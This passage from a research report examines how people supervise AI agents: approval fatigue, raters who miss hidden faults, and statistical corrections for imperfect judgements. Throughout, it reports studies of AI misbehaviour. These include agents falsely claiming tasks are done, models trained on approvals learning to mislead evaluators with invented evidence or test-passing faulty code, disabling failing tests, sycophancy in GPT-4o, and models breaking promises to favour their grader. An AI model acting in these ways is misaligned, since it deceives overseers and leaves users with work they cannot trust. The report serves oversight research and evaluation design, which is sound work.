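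The other explanation is that people have stopped reading the requests. The test supports this, since a careful reader should have refused a clearly dangerous command, and so do some users' accounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit.

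Both explanations can be true, because people may stop reading when most requests are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 does damage that takes an hour to repair. A user who approves everything then loses an average of 3.6 seconds per prompt. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds, the user saves time by not reading. If the damage would take 100 hours to repair, the average loss rises to six minutes and reading is worthwhile, but the user can't know which kind of prompt it is without reading it.

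Users refuse 3% of prompts. If they caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and refused nothing else, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous (0.03/0.136), which is hard to believe. Most refusals are probably about something else, such as a harmless command the user didn't want at that moment, so the approval rate can't be used to estimate how often the agent does something dangerous.

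Some evidence suggests that real users let serious mistakes through. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the agent did something that nobody had explicitly requested and that was harmful enough to affect a live product. Flagged sessions are much more likely than ordinary ones to contain trouble, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary sessions. The severity was also judged by a language model.

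### Why people reject plans

Users of the same coding agent reject 39% of its plans, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain their high approval rate for single steps. But the difference between the two rates doesn't prove that they ignore the prompts for single steps.

We would expect users to reject plans more often than requests to run a test, even if they read both with equal care. A competent plan can still be wrong if the agent and the user understand the task differently, and a user who rejects a plan may only want to change part of it. Once the user has agreed to the plan, a request to run a test raises few such questions.

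Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how coding agents and other tools ask for approval, and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual prompt shows only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so even a careful reader would not know what they were approving.

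A designer could test these explanations by planting equally serious mistakes in plans and in single commands. If users caught far more of the mistakes in plans, the designer could then show the effects of each command in plain words. If users then caught more of the dangerous commands, that would suggest they had lacked information. If they still approved them, inattention would be the better explanation.

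### Fatigue, time pressure and rare failures

Many people deal with repeated prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). A log of approvals misses many of the worst actions, because the user never approved them individually. The reports can't be used to estimate how risky it is to switch prompts off, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

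People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed.

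That may be partly right, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical details or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these interruptions may not have stopped anything dangerous. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent never pauses for permission.

Time pressure probably makes people less careful, though the evidence is self-reported. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that with prompts "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers list time pressure among the factors that affect how closely people supervise an agent, but they did not measure whether people make more mistakes under a deadline.

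People may also be less careful with risky requests than they say. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, yet testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps people are more careful with their own machines, or they mean to be careful but don't recognise a risky request among dozens of others.

Rare failures make it hard for people to learn from experience. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 50 a day, a dangerous one appears about once a month. Nearly every approval is harmless whether or not the developer reads the prompt carefully, so a developer who stops reading may see no reason to start again for weeks.

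Even people who keep checking can miss a failure that leaves no visible sign. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but their checks often would not have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. A visible failure could make them check more carefully, but the effect did not always last. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the approvals to distrust.

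### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, showing fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of showing fewer prompts with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

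One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model approved 8 harmless actions and the user decided on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Asked after screening by a model | Asked according to their own rules |
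|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an action that went too far | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Actions that went too far and were stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The 67% exaggerates the difference, because choosing "never" for a category refused its actions automatically, without a prompt, which removed some of the strictest decisions from the count. But even with those refusals included, the third group stopped fewer of the actions than the first group, by 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

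Participants who made their own rules had set 81% of them to "ask", which put off most decisions. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. People may also have felt protected because they had made rules, though the study can't confirm this. Yan recruited extra people for the third group only, so assignment was not fully random.

Comparing the first two groups better isolates the effect of fewer prompts, since everyone in both saw all seven actions. Approval was slightly higher with fewer prompts, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the result gives no reason to expect that fewer prompts will make a fresh user more careful. Whether they would help a tired user remains unknown, because the study took only about 11 minutes, too little time for people to become as tired as a developer who answers prompts all day.

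Not every approval in this study was a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them probably thought the call was a good idea. Yan counted an action as going too far if the task didn't call for it. That rule is reasonable for testing permissions, but it doesn't measure whether the user was glad of the result.

### Planted mistakes

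Designers can also measure leniency directly by occasionally showing users an action the designers know is bad. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors in an agent's work and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The paper reports no test of whether these proposals make people more careful.

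Measuring how often one person catches errors takes many planted errors. If someone catches about 14% of them, a designer needs roughly 45 to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. At one per working day, that takes nine weeks, during which the person's habits may change. Pooling results from many users is faster but gives little information about any one of them.

The planted actions must also resemble the agent's real mistakes. A command that deletes an entire disk tests whether people are reading at all, but not whether they would notice the agent changing the wrong customer's record. If dangerous-looking prompts become common, people may expect them and read more carefully, which helps safety but makes the measured catch rate higher than the rate without the test. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers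 could use the results to judge their staff.

These measurements matter more if the approvals will also train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, skimmable summaries, and training on those approvals teaches the agent to write more of them, which makes it easier for the next reviewers to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened to a coding agent, but a designer can guard against it by leaving approvals out of the training data if they come from sessions in which the user missed a planted error. This would not remove mistaken approvals from people who paid attention but could not see what was wrong.

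## When raters agree and are wrong

Raters who pay full attention will still approve bad work if they cannot see what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. People watched pairs of short clips of a robot trying to grasp an object and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Anyone watching from the same angle would probably have made the same choice. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

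### More raters, same mistake

Suppose an agent's work has a hidden fault, and 70% of qualified people would approve it. If a designer follows the majority vote of a panel of these people, a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong verdict, even if everyone judges independently.

| Raters | Chance that the majority approves the faulty work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 25 | 98% |
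| 101 | over 99.99% |

Large panels usually help because most people are right about most cases, so they outvote the occasional mistake. When most raters are wrong about a case, they outvote the correct answer, and the designer would also be far too confident in the result. If 70 of 100 raters approve bad work, the formula that Advise uses, with an assumed label accuracy of 80%, gives odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 that the work is good.

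Recording how raters split, as well as the verdict, helps the designer find faults that most raters miss. If sound work usually gets 95% approval, 70% is a warning, and the designer can ask the people who objected what they saw. One person who can point to the fault outweighs any number of approvals. But if a fault fools every rater, nobody objects, and the split doesn't reveal it.

### Confident wording

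*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone can keep raters from noticing a text's faults. Language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to write in different styles. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves.

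| Style | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive texts were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' ranking is uncertain because the 300 texts covered five styles, with only about 60 texts in each. The researchers also knew what they were testing and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in assertive texts that neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

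Agreement statistics would not have revealed this. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement between crowdworkers on factual errors at 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, a level they call good.

### What people see of an agent's work

People often judge an agent by its closing message or final screen, both of which the agent produces or selects. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system they were working on. The rate of false claims ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

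*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports similar results on websites that researchers altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read web pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to Amazon, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. A rater who saw only the confirmation would have had no reason to object. Agents would presumably fail less often on ordinary websites, but a false confirmation would be just as convincing there.

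*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed 31 people using commercial agents but did not ask them to judge the agents' work. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error, and many people using OpenAI's Operator did not notice its errors when they happened.

Trained raters who can replay a whole attempt also seem to miss failures. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 recorded attempts from an earlier dataset that expert annotators had labelled as successes, and judged 8 of them to be failures. The original annotators had usually agreed with one another. With so few cases, the true share of failures among such attempts could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the definition of success, since Rosset and colleagues fail an agent that does something unrequested, such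 as adding a warranty to a purchase.

### How training can favour hidden faults

Training on approvals may make shared errors more important. The argument runs as follows.

1. Raters miss some faults.
2. They therefore approve behaviour that has those faults.
3. Training makes approved behaviour more common.
4. So the faults that remain after training are mostly the ones that raters miss.

Suppose that out of 100 attempts, an agent does 70 well, makes a visible mistake in 20 and a hidden mistake in 10. Raters catch only the visible mistakes, so they approve 80 attempts. If training removes the visible mistakes and leaves the other two outcomes in the same proportion, the agent will do 87.5% of its attempts well, and hidden mistakes will rise from 10% to 12.5%. Approval will rise from 80% to 100%.

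The agent in this example has improved, so the example is not evidence that training on approvals makes agents worse overall. But raters caught two-thirds of its failures before training and now catch none. A designer who measured the raters' specificity before training and relied on that figure afterwards would greatly overestimate the agent's performance.

The agent gets worse only if work with hidden faults earns more approval than good work, or is easier to produce. That can easily happen. An agent that admits it could not fix a bug may get less approval than one that disables the failing test and says the bug is fixed.

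Even a small advantage in approval can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on people's judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result: the effect depends on whether replies that endorse the user's view tend to get higher rewards before training begins.

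The analysis assumes an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user and get a reward of 0.6, while the other half disagree and get 0.4. After training, the share that agree is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2β))

This is 55% when β is 1, 88% when β is 10 and 98% when β is 20. Real training has limited data and never reaches this ideal, so the formula shows how a slight bias can grow but does not predict by how much.

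### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of the argument. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

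The researchers trained the models on automatic imitations of human judgement. For the reading task, they tried one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

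| Task and training signal | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training on evaluations of arguments barely improved the models' accuracy. Afterwards, people's verdicts on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

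Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible people cannot explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained.

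Wen and colleagues also found that the reading model, which had invented evidence before training, invented more plausible evidence afterward and argued more consistently. The programming model's code became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. Before training, its faulty programs typically failed the first test, but afterward they could pass every test.

When the team trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and people approved wrong outputs far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, not training in general, caused the problem.

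The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because the models were small and gave single answers, so nobody had to follow a long series of actions. The rewards also came from two simple tests instead of real approvals, and may have been easier to exploit. But the tests agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

### Thumbs-up marks and GPT-4o

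The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a less controlled example, but it involved real users' approvals. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI had good reason to think these would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong with a reply, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. The company believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

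OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the required ones measured flattery. Its expert testers were not looking for it specifically, and some worried more about the change in tone.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had contributed to the fault, but it also helped reveal it. Perhaps one flattering reply seems merely friendly, and people notice the pattern only over many conversations.

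The case supports the argument about training, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not compare versions trained with and without that data. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Models that side with their grader

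The argument so far does not depend on the model understanding anything, because training reinforces whatever earned approval. A model might also form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

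They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Saved version | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
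|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar preference for the grader's wishes over those of users and developers also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations.

The study used an automated grader, so its results do not show that models learn the weaknesses of human raters. But they suggest that the problem could spread to new kinds of task. A model that predicts its grader will look only at the final screen could exploit this even on a task where nobody has yet approved a hidden fault. Højmark and colleagues also point out that such a model can do well in evaluations for the wrong reason, because it behaves well whenever it predicts that the grader favours good behaviour.

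### Better tools, more time and outcome checks

A designer can break the chain at its first step by helping raters see more, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Rosset and colleagues tried something similar for web agents, using an AI checker that picks the screenshots most relevant to each task requirement. Annotators judged 106 recorded attempts on their own, then judged them again after seeing the checker's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

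Some annotators may simply have deferred to the checker, but they did not always accept its judgments, since it had rejected about 35% of the attempts they still called successes. A designer could measure deference by mixing in some false criticisms and counting how many the annotators accept.

Giving raters more time is a less certain remedy. Three minutes is very little for a long passage, and the people whose answers were treated as correct in Wen's reading task had no time limit. But the people whose evaluations of arguments Wen and colleagues used for training had no time limit either, and the trained model still became more misleading. The fault may lie in the automatic imitation of those people's judgements, which more time would not fix.

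Outcome checks have the strongest evidence. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a shopping assistant. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about the products before deciding whether to buy one. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

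| Assistant trained on judgements made | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, although one served its customers much worse. In a similar test, an assistant trained on judgements made before the outcome claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

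In training, a language model supplied the judgements and the outcomes were simulated. Real people took part only in testing the assistants. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation with errors can still help, provided the assistant's words cannot influence it. For example, if the simulation wrongly marks one purchase in ten as satisfactory, the assistant cannot raise that figure by making bolder claims.

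Checking a real outcome can take a lot of time. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert reviews of research ideas before and after other researchers carried out the ideas. The 43 projects took an average of 103 hours each. Before the projects, reviewers gave ideas from an AI agent an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for ideas from human experts. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8.

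The reviewers did not know whether an idea came from AI or a human, and some took part at both stages. The final gap between AI and human ideas could be due to chance, but the larger fall in scores for AI ideas probably isn't. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, and they overlooked missing comparisons and high costs that became obvious once there were results. Si and colleagues therefore found that many experts shared an error that favoured AI ideas, and such an error can reverse a comparison.

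An outcome check also covers only the outcomes it tests. If it confirms that an agent sent a report but not that the figures are right, training can still favour wrong figures. The same problem remains for a smaller set of faults, so designers need to keep looking for faults their current checks miss.

### Shared errors and shared tastes

A rater may reasonably prefer a short, confident report to a long, hesitant one when both are accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated its overall quality, and some of that may be taste. But people who notice fewer factual errors in assertive texts are making a mistake, because a text's tone does not change whether its facts are right.

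A designer can show raters the fault or the outcome and ask again. Raters who still approve are expressing a preference, and the rest had missed something. The shoppers who lowered their ratings by more than a point had wanted a suitable product as well as a pleasant conversation.

It also helps to ask raters separate questions about the quality of an agent's work, the accuracy of its report, and the report's style. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the first two, since an agent can report unfinished work accurately or describe successful work wrongly. But a rater's judgment on one question may still influence their answers to the others. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers replies to the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, although the mismatch didn't affect whether the facts were right.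 Rewriting every report in the same plain style before anyone checks it would remove differences in style as a source of confusion.

Users are sometimes right when the official check is wrong. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities. In 138 of the 343 cases it counted as lost actions, the agent had correctly stopped because the user asked it to. The simulated users considered 62% of those tasks done, but the benchmark still scored them against the original instruction.

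OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, makes the point that no single style will suit everyone when a product has 500 million weekly users with different tastes. Letting people choose a warmer or cooler tone would serve those tastes, but it would not fix a reply that encourages someone to act on a harmful impulse, because the person may approve of the reply without foreseeing the consequences.

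## Estimating an agent's quality from imperfect judgements

A designer who suspects that raters miss some faults can estimate how many, but only with information beyond the approvals. The most direct source is a set of cases whose correct verdict the designer knows from a real outcome, a reliable test or a long investigation. The designer mixes these cases, unmarked, with the others the raters judge. The share of good cases the raters approve estimates their sensitivity, s, and the share of bad cases they reject estimates their specificity, t. The correction described earlier requires both figures.

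### Cases with known answers

The number of known cases limits the precision of the corrected estimate, because s and t are estimated from those cases. The lenient raters described earlier approve 95% of good work and 80% of bad work, so an approval rate of 92% means the agent's quality is 80%. But if the designer estimated s and t from 100 good cases and 100 bad ones, the margin of error on that 80% is about 25 points, however many approvals the designer collects.

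*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for this margin. In its example of a stricter judge, with s at 0.9 and t at 0.7, about 200 known cases are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually easy because the judge approves 30% of the answers, the same share it would approve if every answer were wrong. The estimate is therefore zero, and the interval has no lower half. If the judge approved 70% of the answers, the formula would require about 540 known cases. The paper also suggests starting with ten good and ten bad cases, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

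The known cases must also resemble the ones the designer wants to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs of points with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates also apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

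A correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference of five points and a judge whose s + t − 1 was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both models' approval rates with the judge's error rates for just one of them gave a difference further from the truth than the raw approval rates did.

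### Repeated cases and shared raters

A designer without known answers can still learn about raters' accuracy by showing them the same case twice. A rater who is right with probability C, and whose errors are independent, repeats a verdict with probability C² + (1 − C)². The workers who labelled robot clips for Yu and colleagues repeated 76.3% of their good-or-bad labels, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%. That is an upper limit, because someone who misjudges a clip the same way both times still counts as consistent.

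Repeats don't help if a strict rater judges one agent and a lenient rater judges the other. As with numerical ratings, the remedy is to have every rater judge every agent on the same tasks, without knowing which agent is which. This removes the effect of differences in strictness, but not the effect of errors that all the raters share.

### Inferring accuracy from the votes

When several people have judged the same cases, a statistical model can estimate the raters' accuracy and the correct verdicts together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the standard method to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled video clips, used it to combine annotators' labels. In outline:

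1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Measure each rater's error rates against that guess.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each case is to be good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 attempts by an agent.

| Who approved | Attempts | Majority verdict | Chance of being good after one round | Chance once the figures settle |
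|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 48 | Good | over 99% | 99% |
| Ana and one other | 6 | Good | 93% | 82% |
| Ben and Cleo only | 9 | Good | 76% | 33% |
| Ana only | 1 | Bad | 19% | 13% |
| Ben only or Cleo only | 20 | Bad | 5% | 2% |
| Nobody | 16 | Bad | under 1% | under 1% |

The majority approves 63 attempts and rejects 37. If we treat these verdicts as correct, Ana approves 54 of the 63 good attempts (86%) and rejects 36 of the 37 bad ones (97%). Ben and Cleo each approve 60 of the good ones (95%) but reject only 27 of the bad ones (73%).

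Now take the nine attempts that Ben and Cleo approved and Ana rejected. The odds that such an attempt is good are

(63/37) × (0.143/0.973) × (0.952/0.270) × (0.952/0.270) ≈ 3.1

The first fraction is the odds that any attempt is good, before considering its ratings. Each of the others is how often a rater gives that verdict on good work, divided by how often they give it on bad work. Odds of 3.1 to 1 mean each of these attempts has a 76% chance of being good, whereas the majority vote treated them as certainly good.

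In the next round, each of the nine attempts counts as 76% good and 24% bad. That raises Ana's estimated accuracy and lowers Ben's and Cleo's, which reduces the estimated chance that each of the nine is good. When the estimates stop changing, that chance is 33%, so the model rates the nine as probably bad even though the majority approved them. It also estimates that 56% of the agent's attempts are good, and that Ben and Cleo each reject only 62% of bad work. The estimates move this way because Ben and Cleo each approved ten attempts that nobody else did, while Ana approved only one.

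*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and may each have a different bias. The method is a poor choice when they all have the same bias.

### When the majority shares an error

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that, for any given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. The flight-booking agent described earlier gets 60 of 100 bookings right, books the wrong date on 25 but reports success, and visibly fails on 15. Ben and Cleo read only its closing messages, so both approve the same 85, including the 25 with the wrong date. Ana opens every booking and always judges it correctly.

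The majority also approves 85. Measured against it, Ben and Cleo make no errors, while Ana appears to reject 25 good attempts. The next round changes nothing, because the model now treats Ben's and Cleo's votes as always correct. Ana, the only rater who noticed the wrong dates, gets the worst score, and a designer who removes unreliable raters would dismiss her. The model also fits the votes perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem, but checking the votes on a few bookings with known dates would.

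Even with each rater's true error rates, a model that treats the raters' errors as independent can be badly wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of which nearly always vote alike. On an item where those two disagree, the independent model gives one answer a probability of 97%, when the true probability is 4%. The example is contrived, since the two similar judges are wrong more often than right. But the paper also proves that, for some patterns of shared error, even an unlimited number of better-than-chance judges would not fix the independent model's mistakes. The paper's alternative model, which also estimates which judges tend to vote together, did better on three real sets of labels from language models.

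We can express the cost of shared errors as a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *SynthAVE* (2026) put 21 automatic judges at 2.6 votes, with a correlation of 0.36. At that correlation no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1/0.36, or 2.8. Human raters may have more varied blind spots than language models trained on similar text, but a designer needs known answers to find out.

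Evidence from outside the panel can also break the deadlock. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* extends Advise, the algorithm that learns from "right" and "wrong" labels, to several trainers of unknown accuracy. The agent starts from what its own rewards suggest about which action is best, combines this with the labels to get a probability P that a given action is the best one, and estimates a trainer's accuracy on that action as

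C = (P × "right" labels + (1 − P) × "wrong" labels) / all labels

Suppose a trainer has called an action right three times and wrong once. If P is 0.9, the estimate of C is (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. If P is 0.2, the estimate is (0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35, and the agent will start treating the trainer's praise as evidence that an action is wrong. The agent recalculates P with the new C, repeats the step, and averages the results over the situations it meets.

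In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimate of each trainer's accuracy converged on the true value. The trainers erred at random, so the test didn't cover mistakes that trainers share. The game's score could in principle reveal shared mistakes, but many designers collect approvals because they have no such score.

### How many raters an automatic judge is worth

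Many designers use an automatic judge for most evaluations and want to know how it compares with people. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined verdict is as useful as the judge's.

To calculate a judge's rater equivalence, a designer sets aside one rater's verdicts and scores how well the judge predicts them. The designer then scores how well one other rater predicts the same verdicts, then two raters combined, then three, and repeats the process with different raters set aside. Suppose one rater scores 80, two score 84 and the judge scores 83. The judge's rater equivalence is 1.75, which means it does as well as a process that consults one rater on every case and a second on three-quarters of them.

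Resnick and colleagues applied the measure to three existing systems. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after its stated probabilities were adjusted to match actual frequencies. A system that rated the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person about half the events would have been more informative. Reddit votes, often from hundreds or thousands of people, were worth about 2.39 raters in predicting which of two images someone would prefer.

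These figures depend on how the designer combines the human verdicts. When the Reddit comparison used simple vote shares instead of properly estimated probabilities, the human panels did worse, so the classifier's equivalence rose from 7.63 raters to 11.41. The 7.63 is also imprecise. Each rater beyond the first few adds little to a panel's score, so a small change in the classifier's score greatly changes the equivalent number of raters.

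The procedure scores the judge against one person at a time, rather than against a majority vote as is usual. If 60% of users would accept a certain kind of work, a judge that always accepts it agrees with 60% of users. The same judge would score nearly 100% against the majority vote of a large panel, which hides the 40% who object.

That argument applies when opinions legitimately differ, but agreement with people can mislead when there is a right answer. Resnick and colleagues describe human labels that are 90% accurate and a judge that matches them 90% of the time. The judge could be right every time, or it could repeat every human mistake, add as many of its own and be right only 80% of the time. A judge that reads only closing messages would have a high rater equivalence if the human raters also read only those messages. Training an agent to score well with the judge may also change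 the agent's work in ways that make an old estimate worthless.

### METR's study of merged code

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that used known cases to correct expert judgements of coding agents. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with automatic tests that a solution must pass. METR wanted to know how many passing solutions a project would accept.

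METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which code enters a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and decided whether to accept each one or request revisions. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. The main analysis uses the maintainers' decisions on changes that had passed the tests, and counts every change that failed them as rejected.

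The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' scores by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 34/68, or 50%. All of the human-written changes pass the automatic tests, so scores from those tests need no correction.

This is the known-answer formula with s = 0.68 and t = 1. It allows for maintainers rejecting good changes but assumes they never accept bad ones. They rejected nearly all of a small set of changes that had failed the tests, but faults the tests miss are probably harder for people to notice too. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of all the changes were good.

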